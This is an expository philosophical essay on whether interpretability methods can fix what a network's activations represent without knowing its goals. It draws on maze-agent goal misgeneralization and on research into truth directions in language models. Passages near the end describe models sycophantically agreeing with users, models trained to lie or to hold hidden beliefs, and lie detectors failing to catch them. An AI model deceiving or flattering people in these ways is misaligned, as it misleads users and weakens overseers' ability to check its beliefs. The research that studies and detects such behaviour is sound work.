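# Can a representation's content be fixed without knowing the system's goals?

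## What it means for an activation to represent something, and why goals might matter

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes on new numbers. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the numbers the layers compute, called activations, differ from input to input. A list of activations from one place in the network is an activation vector. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation, and a direction in that space is a pattern in which some activations rise while others fall.

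Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network is doing, in terms people can understand, by examining its internals. Much of this work ends in claims about representation, such as that one direction stands for the truth of a sentence or that one unit stands for a curve in an image. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes such claims true, mostly with brains in mind. Several of their theories hold that what a state represents depends on what the state, or the system around it, is for. One of the main hopes for interpretability, which Chalmers (2025) describes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is to learn an AI system's goals and plans from its internal processes. But if we must already know a system's purpose to tell what its states represent, examining those states may be a poor way to discover that purpose.

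### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. In one experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still navigated the maze competently, but it went to the corner instead of to the cheese.

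The same group trained a series of related agents whose cheese could lie anywhere within a corner region of a given size. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the agent whose region was five squares by five. This network has 3.5 million weights, receives the maze as a small colour image and chooses at each step between four moves and standing still. About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with high values near the cheese. In channel 55, for instance, the patch of high values moves when the cheese moves. They concluded that they had located "internal goal representations" in the network.

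Researchers still use this design. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt it as "cheese in the corner", and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained maze agents on target objects that vary in colour and shape.

### Vehicle, content and attitude

The claim about channel 55 has several parts that are easy to confuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the standard philosophical distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is whatever in the system does the representing, here a pattern of activations in channel 55. The content is what the vehicle represents, or how it represents things as being, here perhaps that there is cheese at a certain spot. Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both. The forum essay *What the hell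 is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means a part of a network, connected to other parts by weights, and sometimes a thing in the picture, such as a dog's snout.

Identifying a representation's vehicle doesn't settle its content. The patch in channel 55 might represent cheese, a blob of a certain colour, the source of reward, or the square on which the episode ends, since these were all in the same place in every training maze. A theory of content explains what makes one of these answers correct, or why none of them is. It should also allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a state's content does not match how things are. For example, if the patch means "cheese here" and an experimenter raises the activation at an empty part of the corridor, the network represents cheese where there is none.

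A system's attitude toward a proposition also matters. Williams and colleagues point out that believing the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, although the proposition is the same. For Chalmers, this is a main reason why safety researchers need more than a list of the concepts active in a system, because an AI system that believes a war has broken out and one that has a war as its goal may both contain a representation of war. His simplest example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. Belief-like states are descriptive, meaning they represent how things are, while goal-like states are directive, meaning they represent how things are to be made.

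Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* describes a view, shared by many philosophers, that a theory of belief and desire must explain two things, which people usually treat separately: how an inner representation gets its content, and what puts it in the "belief box" or the "desire box".

Channel 55 shows how easily the two kinds of state can be confused. In maze research, "goal" often means the target square, so a channel that tracks the cheese tracks the goal in that sense, but it need not contain a goal in the sense of something the agent is trying to bring about. "The cheese is over there" and "get over there" would both activate the same part of the grid, and in an agent that heads for cheese, both would affect its movements in much the same way. When Mini and colleagues subtracted from the activations the difference that the presence of cheese makes, the effect was often the same as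 if the network had not perceived any cheese at that location. This result favours the descriptive reading, since the subtraction looks more like removing information than removing a desire.

### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from a network's activations. To build one for the maze agent, a researcher could record activations in thousands of mazes, label each maze by whether the cheese is in its left or right half, train the classifier on most of the recordings, and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations carry this information in a form the classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. The method also needs correct labels, and Chalmers observes that it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

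Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another and checks whether the output changes. Mini and colleagues did this with the eleven cheese-tracking channels in 200 mazes, looking at the agent's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge. Activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed that move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests that they also carry something else about the maze that affects the agent's move.

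In steering, the researcher pushes the activations in a chosen direction and watches the behaviour. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to a high value, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. This did not work for every location, and moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network must have other cheese-tracking mechanisms that the researchers had not found. They also built a "cheese vector" *v* by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. They then steered the agent by replacing the activations *a* with *a* + α*v*, for some number α. Setting α = −1 made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but α = +1 had little effect, which suggests that *v* does not simply control how much the agent wants cheese.

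A sparse autoencoder is a separate two-layer network, though it may have a great many units. Researchers train it to reproduce a network's activation vectors after passing them through a middle layer in which almost every unit is zero for any given input. They hope that each of the few active units will correspond to something a person can name. Chalmers discusses the best-known case, from 2024, in which an autoencoder with 34 million units, trained on activations from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, had a unit that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, the model kept talking about the bridge. The method's great advantage over a probe is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, though a person or another model still has to examine what activates a unit and name it.

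These methods find correlations and effects. For example, a pattern occurs when the cheese is there, and changing the pattern sends the mouse elsewhere. Concluding from this that the pattern represents cheese requires a view about which facts fix content. Candidates include information and structure, training history, how the system uses a state, and the purposes of the people around the system.

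### What a system is for

Some of those views involve purpose, and "what the system is for" can mean at least four things, which differ even for the mouse.

It can mean a selected function, which is the effect that led natural selection, learning or training to keep or strengthen a component. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models. It argues that training favours weights that reduce the model's error much as evolution favours traits that help an animal survive, although mutations are random and changes to weights are not. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also allows functions to come from learning and design, not only evolution. If channel 55 has its present form because it helped the agent get to the cheese and collect the reward, then its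 selected function is to help the agent do so.

It can also mean a deployment function, which is what designers, deployers or users use the system to do, and what a component contributes to that. This function can change without any change to the system's weights. A games company might use the maze agent to collect cheese, but Langosco and colleagues used theirs to demonstrate a failure, and an agent that reliably fetched the cheese would have been useless for that.

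A scientist may have in mind the task, meaning the performance they are trying to explain, whether or not the system aims at it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the task is to solve the maze, but it may matter a good deal if the task is to find food by any route, including over the top, because it shows where the rat could climb. The rat and its brain are the same under both descriptions. Similarly, one investigator might want to explain how the maze agent avoids dead ends and another why it turns left at a particular fork, and they would count different information as useful.

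Finally, there is the system's own goal, the outcome it steers towards across varied circumstances. Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent's "intended objective", the reward its designers train it on, from its "behavioral objective", the reward it appears to optimise in new surroundings. Their mouse's intended objective was the cheese, but its behavioural objective was the corner. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied behaved less consistently. In roughly 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese in about 71%, and three simple measurements of distance predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would. The researchers took this to mean that the agent has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

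Even a single goal is hard to state exactly. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a similar mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or would be content to claim it and eat it later.

### The circularity argument

With these distinctions in place, the worry about reading goals from activations can be set out as an argument.

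1. To find a system's goal by looking inside it, an investigator has to read the content of its internal states.
2. The content of those states depends on what the system is for.
3. What the system is for is its goal.
4. So the investigator has to know the goal first.

Step 1 rests on the idea that activations are only numbers until somebody says what they are about. Rajcic and Søgaard write that attempts to detect goals mechanistically "turn on the semantics of internal states". Beliefs matter as well as goals, since a mouse that turns away from the cheese may not want it, or may be wrong about where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent moving around a grid may miss its target because it is mistaken about the grid, even if its moves are sensible given what it believes. The researchers therefore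 decode the agent's map from its activations before judging whether its moves serve the goal.

A large family of theories supports step 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that the contents of mental representations depend at least partly on functions. Scientists often reason similarly. Baker and colleagues find that when researchers reserve the word "representation" for useful information, what counts as useful varies with the goals they ascribe to the system. The conclusion follows only if "what the system is for" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3, and the phrase has four possible meanings. Step 3 can seem too obvious to need stating because "the mouse is for getting cheese" and "the mouse's goal is to get cheese" sound so alike.

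A researcher wants to know whether the maze agent is pursuing the cheese or the corner, and finds channel 55. On this argument, the researcher can't use the channel as evidence before deciding whether it represents cheese or merely something that went along with cheese in training. That decision depends on what the agent is for. If what the agent is for is whatever it is pursuing, the researcher has to answer the original question before the channel can help answer it.

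Wu (2026) similarly argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the main theories of mind presuppose a system already organised to represent when they try to explain how representation first arises. The circularity argument is instead about what determines which things a system represents, assuming that it does represent things.

The question has two readings, and a remark by the philosopher David Lewis helps to separate them. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis then says that this investigator is only a way of dramatising the problem. He is asking how the physical facts make it the case that Karl believes one thing and desires another, not how anybody could find out about Karl's mind.

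The circularity argument can be read as a claim about what makes content claims true. On this reading, facts about content and facts about goals each hold partly because of the other. Step 1 is currently about investigators, so it would have to be reworded to something like "having a goal is, at least in part, having a directive state with the right content." Channel 55 would then represent cheese partly because the agent's goal is to reach cheese, and the agent would have that goal partly because some state inside it represents cheese. The worry is that neither fact has an independent basis. More data would not help, since even Lewis's all-knowing investigator would have no independent fact to start from.

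The argument can be read as a claim about knowledge. On this reading, the facts may be definite, but an investigator needs to know the goal to work out the contents and the contents to work out the goal. This could happen even if goals play no part in making content claims true. Suppose that training history alone settles what channel 55 represents. A team with the training records could look up what the cheese coincided with and which effects earned reward. A team with only the finished weights could not, and might rely on a guess about the mouse's goal instead.

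Conversely, suppose the mouse's goal does help make it true that channel 55 represents cheese. A team could still move the cheese around in a few thousand mazes, watch where the mouse goes, form a view of its goal and use that to interpret the channel. This would avoid the circle in what can be known, though the team would not have found the goal by looking inside the network.

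## The view that content comes from information or structure alone

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone wants to know about it, although burning wood has no goals and smoke has no function of warning people. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build an account of knowledge and meaning out of relations like this one. If content needs nothing more, step 2 of the circularity argument is false, and a researcher could work out what channel 55 represents by measuring what it correlates with, before knowing the mouse's goals.

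### Dretske's condition and a measure of information

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* summarises Dretske's theory, on which a state carries the information that *p* only if its occurrence, under suitable background conditions, gives *p* a probability of 1. A working thermometer that reads 20 degrees carries the information that the room is at 20 degrees only if no other temperature would produce that reading. A state therefore cannot carry the information that *p* when *p* is false. To allow for error, Dretske held that a state represents *p* if it carried the information that *p* at the end of the learning period in which the subject acquired it, even if it later occurs when *p* is false. Other philosophers require less, for instance that the state make *p* more probable.

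Few activations in a neural network would make anything certain, so a measure that comes in degrees is more useful. Information theory supplies one. The entropy of a variable *X*, measured in bits, is the uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

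I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a researcher runs the maze agent in 100 mazes and notes which half of the maze the cheese is in and which half of channel 55 has the higher activations. The counts here are invented.

| | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Channel higher on the left | 40 | 10 |
| Channel higher on the right | 10 | 40 |

The cheese is on each side half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. When the channel is higher on one side, the cheese is on that side in 80% of cases, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.28 bits. A higher value on the left doesn't meet Dretske's strict condition for carrying the information that the cheese is on the left, because the cheese is on the right in 20% of those cases. It does meet the weaker condition, because it raises the probability that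 the cheese is on the left from 50% to 80%.

Nothing in this calculation mentions what the mouse, the channel or the researcher is for. That is the attraction of the view.

### Probes as a way of measuring information

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that informational theories explain why probes matter. On these theories, if a classifier can almost always determine from a system's activations alone whether a cat is present, those activations probably represent the cat.

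However, mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) discusses an encrypted document, which has exactly as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version does. A network also computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain more information about a sentence's topic than the sentence itself. If mutual information were all that mattered, the raw text would be as good a representation of its topic as anything inside the model.

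Hewitt and colleagues therefore use a theory of usable information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of functions V can extract. The usable information that activations R carry about a property Y is I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R), where H_V(Y|R) is the lowest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any function in V can achieve when it predicts Y from R. A linear probe estimates this quantity for the family of linear functions. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately do not say which family is correct. One common defence of linear probes is that the network's next step is largely linear, but this defence already appeals to how the system can use the activations.

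### The search for a truth direction

The most thorough test of this approach is the search for a "truth direction" in language models, a direction in activation space along which true statements score high and false ones low. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations for sentences such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. On common facts, the classifiers were over 80% accurate. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance, when they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", even when the classifiers had had some training on other negated sentences.

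Marks and Tegmark (2023) built simpler datasets for *The Geometry of Truth*. The statements are about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger, and each set has a negated or reversed counterpart. Their preferred probe is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the two larger models they studied, with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations. Number comparisons and translations have little in common except that they are true or false, so this is good evidence for a fairly general direction.

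The probes may have been detecting how likely the text was rather than whether it was true. Among the Spanish translations, a sentence's truth and the probability the largest model assigns it have a correlation of 0.95. Among the negated translations, the correlation is −0.89, because the likely completion often makes a negated sentence false, just as "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood diverge.

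*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests a different rival explanation, that truth probes track wording rather than truth. A predictor given only the words of the sentences, and trained on city statements and their negations, classified about 50% of negated Spanish translations correctly, while the two models' truth probes classified about 96% and 99% correctly. But when the wording predictor was trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences, it got every sentence wrong, and the smaller model's probe got only 7% right. For that model and that pair of datasets, the "truth" direction behaved much like a summary of the surface form.

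In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure on negations by proposing two directions instead of one. The first, *g*, points from false to true in every sentence. The second, *p*, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Changing a sentence from false to true therefore shifts the activations by *g* + *p* if it is affirmative and by *g* − *p* if it is negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this to find both directions in a small model. It writes each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false), measures the two shifts, and takes their sum for *g* and their difference for *p*.

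A little algebra shows why the early classifiers failed. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences points along *g* + *p*. On negated sentences, the gap between its average score for true statements and for false ones is

(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

The probe still works if *g* is longer than *p*, is useless if they are equally long, and classifies true sentences as false if *p* is longer. Bürger and colleagues used both directions to build a classifier that identified lies in 52 more realistic scenarios with about 94% accuracy.

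Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the measurement at every layer of a 32-layer model. At layer 7, the polarity direction *p* accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and *g* for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had examined, each accounts for about a third, and after that *g* accounts for more than *p*. Probe results follow the same pattern. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative city statements ranks the negated ones almost perfectly backwards, but in the middle layers it ranks them correctly. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

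How well the later direction generalizes depends on the test statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple statements also work on statements joined by "and" and, less well, on those joined by "or". But Poulis and colleagues found that these probes fail on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact rotates the direction by almost 90 degrees.

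In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes for five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth. Probes for any one kind worked well on the others, but they did barely better than chance when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, or when the user had asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the settings together did well on all of them, so the narrower probes had missed information that was there. The researchers then removed the direction this probe had found, trained again and found another at right angles to it. The first five directions were all accurate across domains. Information alone gives no reason to call one of them the model's representation of truth and the other four by-products.

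### Truth, or something that goes with it

Even if everyone agreed on a single direction, it could represent something other than truth. Researchers need undisputed facts to label a dataset, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that for such facts "true" coincides with "true and easily verifiable online" and with "true and believed by most Westerners". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add "reasonableness" and being "widely believed by experts". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed". If two labels agree on every sentence in the dataset, a probe's accuracy on it can't show which one the direction represents.

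Experiments can rule out some rival interpretations of what a truth probe measures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a probe to separate false statements that people of an earlier era believed from statements that were false by that era's standards. This probe's direction is almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe is not measuring whether some community once accepted a claim. The possibility that it measures what people commonly believe now is harder to rule out, because most of a model's training text comes from people who hold those beliefs.

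There is also a positive reason to take that rival seriously. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue that a network trained to predict text learns to separate true from false because falsehoods cluster. In a set of annotated news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned had definitely not happened. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. A model that has just read one falsehood can therefore improve its predictions by treating another as more likely.

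Ravfogel and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small network. Each training example contains two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with their nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. Inferring the kind of example from the first fact reduces the uncertainty about the second answer. As the number of possible answers grows, this reduction approaches the entropy of a coin with bias ρ. The network first memorised the facts and then developed a linear separation between true and false. Here "true" means "the answer that usually follows this subject in the training data", so a popular myth would count as true. If large models acquire their truth directions in the same way, the directions may follow what the training text mostly says, which usually happens to be true.

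Another candidate is what the model itself takes to be true, which lie detection needs to identify. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The study discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. This makes sense for testing knowledge the model has, but it means that the assistant's usual answer matches the facts on every remaining question. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie, and Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

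Language models may still represent truth. But this suggests that the informational theory's best reply to "it could be something else" is to keep varying the inputs until we can distinguish truth from every rival content, and we can't yet distinguish truth from some of those rivals.

### Matching structures

On a structural theory, which also makes no appeal to purpose, content depends on relations among states rather than on each state separately. A set of states represents a set of things at least partly because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. This idea is appealing for language models, many of which have encountered cities and colours only through text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the required match as a relation-preserving map. For example, the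 map might pair states that are close together in activation space with things that resemble each other.

The classic example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Williams discusses similar findings in language models. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave three models colour words and found that similarities among the resulting activations matched those among the colours in a standard three-dimensional colour space. The match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark later found directions along which activations for historical events were ordered by date.

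Matching structures are too easy to find for a match alone to fix content. Any thousand activation vectors can be paired at random with any thousand villages. If two vectors count as "linked" whenever their villages are neighbours, the vectors map the villages perfectly. Versions of this objection go back at least to 1928. A defender of the theory can fairly reply that "linked" is a rigged relation and distance in activation space isn't. This reply excludes the villages, but an unrigged match can still be a coincidence or a by-product of some other match. Williams suggests that the models in the colour study may be matching the statistics of colour words, such as which other words "turquoise" tends to appear near. Those statistics resemble the colours, so the activations would too, which is a structural form of the "commonly believed" problem.

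Williams argues that a correspondence helps to fix content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its successful performance. This requires, first, that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and perhaps their shades could be mapped onto something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal structure matches the external one. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might be sensitive to the neural distances, but the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

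Some evidence for the first part comes from language models, where researchers have found a vector that often moves the output towards a country's capital when added to the activations for that country. The second part requires a decision about what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone has heard yet. A language model that still completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" now fails if its task is to name capitals, which depends on matching the political map, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, which depends on matching a body of text.

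So the repaired theory needs a standard of success as well as structure, and Williams looks for one in the model's training. That standard doesn't have to be a goal, since a model can succeed or fail at predicting text without steering towards any outcome of its own. Still, the theory can't keep its answer to the asteroid example without saying what the system is supposed to do.

### Labels and the distribution of inputs

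Before measuring anything, a researcher using an informational theory has to choose the labels, which inputs to measure over, and how often each kind of input appears, even though such theories seem to need no standard of success.

The second choice can change the result even when the network stays the same. In the invented example, channel 55 was higher on the correct side in 80% of mazes and had 0.28 bits of mutual information with the cheese's position. If the cheese is on the left in 90% of mazes and the channel is just as reliable on each side, the mutual information falls to about 0.10 bits. If the cheese is always on the same side, the mutual information is zero. The first mouse was trained on mazes like this, so over those mazes nothing in its network could have carried information about which half the cheese was in.

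Whether a state carries information about truth can depend on the set of sentences considered, as negation shows. Suppose a state registers only whether a city and a country belong together, and half the pairs in a dataset do. Over affirmative sentences, the state has 1 bit of information about truth, since each sentence is true exactly when the pair belongs together. Over negated sentences, it also has 1 bit, since each sentence is true exactly when the pair doesn't belong together. Over an equal mixture of the two, it has none.

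In an experiment from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the bit from the model's activations on ally trials, then tested it on rival trials with a model that had learned to lie to rivals every time. The probe scored 0.006, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the training labels fit both equally well, and the same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. A new probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the truth, using the same activations. It also had about twice as many examples, so the better labels may not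 fully explain the improvement, but its score shows that the truth could still be read from the activations.

Labels reflect the investigator's interests only in that someone has to decide what to ask. Once the labels, inputs and probe family are fixed, the amount of usable information is a fact about the network and doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. The choice of labels matters more when a researcher goes from "these activations carry information about truth" to "these activations represent truth". The activations also carry information about the prescribed answer, so a theory of content has to explain why they represent one rather than the other.

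The choice of inputs could more easily introduce a purpose. If the relevant inputs are those on which the model is supposed to be honest, as in Jayabahu's ally trials, the measurement already depends on someone's view of what the model should do. The same is true if they are inputs typical of the model's intended use. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend testing for accuracy where the model should have true beliefs given its training, because they think true beliefs ought to help explain its success. This is a reasonable way to look for beliefs, but it relies on a notion of success, much as Williams's account does.

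A strict informational theorist can avoid all this by choosing the inputs the network received in training. This is close to Dretske's learning period, and it refers only to what happened, so it doesn't depend on the system's goals or its designers' wishes. But it leaves a long list of candidate contents. For channel 55, the list would include all four earlier candidates (cheese, blob, reward and final square), because things that always coincided in training have exactly the same mutual information with the channel.

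## The view that content comes from functions acquired in training

Dretske came to think that information was not enough to fix content, and from 1986 he held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This view belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on functions, usually selected ones. Applying it to channel 55 means asking why training kept the channel, as well as what its activity coincided with. Cheese, a coloured blob, reward and the final square always went together in the training mazes, but they may not all help explain why the network has a channel like this one.

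Teleosemantics therefore accepts step 2 of the circularity argument, that content depends on what something is for. But that purpose can't come from anybody's beliefs or wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using functions to explain where content originally comes from would be circular if those functions depended on states that already had content. Wu doubts that teleosemantics can explain how representation first arises, but grants that biological functions avoid this circularity, because we can say what natural selection favoured without interpreting anything as a representation.

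### Selected functions

In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander gave an influential definition of biological function. A part's function is to do whatever parts of that type did to help the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, provided that this effect caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Because the definition depends on what earlier parts did, a part can have a function it cannot perform. For example, a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating cheese can occur where there is no cheese, which is how these theories allow for misrepresentation.

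A part can also lose its function. Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors because they were good for flying, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Some philosophers conclude that only recent selection determines a part's function. Another proposal is that a part keeps its function while there is no variation to select from, as long as it is still useful. Both ideas matter for language models, which go through several rounds of training with different aims.

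Many defenders of teleosemantics also allow functions to come from learning. Justin Garson argues that selection requires only that some items last while others don't, even if none of them copies itself, so competition between brain connections, in which some survive and others don't, would qualify. This makes his version the easiest to apply to artificial neural networks, whose weights don't copy themselves either.

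### From functions to contents

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. *Teleosemantics*, a book chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, describes how listeners run into the trees at one call, look up at another and look down at the third. The first call is about leopards because climbing a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is present. Papineau borrows his terms from Ruth Millikan, who calls the monkey that gives the alarm the producer and the monkey that responds the consumer. She finds the same arrangement inside a single animal, between its sensory and motor systems. To find a state's content on Millikan's theory, we first identify the consumer's function. We then look at past occasions when the consumer performed that function in the usual way, and ask what the state had to match for this to happen.

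The states often form a set that a single rule connects to the world. When a honeybee dances for other bees, the length and direction of its run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. Similarly, the position of the patch of high values in channel 55's grid corresponds to a position in the maze. Earlier layers produce the patch, and later layers use it in choosing a move. Training gave the later layers their present form because their moves earned reward, which they did when the patch lay where the reward was, whatever the colour of the cheese. On Millikan's theory, the patch plausibly means something like "the rewarding thing is here". In the invented example where the channel was right in 80% of mazes, it failed Dretske's original test, but Millikan requires only that the match held often enough for the consumer, here the later layers, to benefit.

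To apply this theory, a researcher has to know which effects of the later layers earned reward and what conditions made them earn it. This means knowing the purpose of the training run rather than the system's own goals.

In Neander's own theory, a state's content depends on what causes the state rather than on what uses it. She holds that sensory systems have response functions. A visual system may have the function of entering a certain state in response to something red, and that state then represents red. Since selection can favour only a sensitivity that a system has, the content must be something that can cause the state.

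A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski separates the two theories. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the climbers survive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the state means "no snorf here" on Millikan's theory, since the absence of snorf is what made climbing worthwhile. On Neander's it means "red", since the kimu's brains respond to red and can't detect snorf. (Philosophers more often have this argument about what a frog's brain represents when the frog snaps at a fly.)

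Neander's theory therefore favours "cheese-coloured shape here" for channel 55. The network's input is an image of the maze that doesn't show the reward, so reward can't cause the patch. The pixels are closer to the patch in the causal chain than the object in the maze is, so Neander adds a condition to explain why the patch isn't about them. Training favoured responding to the pixels because that was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the patch represents the object. To apply this theory, a researcher needs to know which sensitivities training favoured and which of them were means to others.

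Nicholas Shea's theory, published in 2018, starts from an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Some process must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Shea then asks which relations between the system's internal states and its surroundings explain how it achieves that outcome. These relations can be correlations, as in the informational theories, or structural matches, as in the structural theories. The theory doesn't divide a system into producers and consumers, which is an advantage when applying it to networks whose parts are densely connected.

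The maze agent reaches the cheese in many different mazes, and reward stabilised this behaviour. Shea calls an outcome like this a task function. Channel 55's correlation with the cheese's position helps explain how the agent reaches it, so the channel's content concerns where the cheese is. The system's history determines its task function, regardless of which performance an investigator wants to explain. Shea also allows a designer's plan to supply the function instead, in which case a researcher would need to know about the designer's intentions.

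With that exception, none of these theories requires a researcher to know what the finished agent is pursuing. The designers' intentions don't determine the function either. Langosco and colleagues wanted their mouse to find cheese, but the cheese was always in the same corner during training, so following the cheese earned no more reward than heading for the corner. If the weights that training strengthened only pushed the mouse towards the corner, then their selected function is to push it there.

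### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Networks usually learn by an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent, or a variant of it. At each step, it measures the network's error, or loss, on a random sample of the training data. It works out how a slight change to each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. If L is the loss and η is a small number, the change to a weight w is

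Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes this as cumulative selection, with the network's weights as the features under selection.

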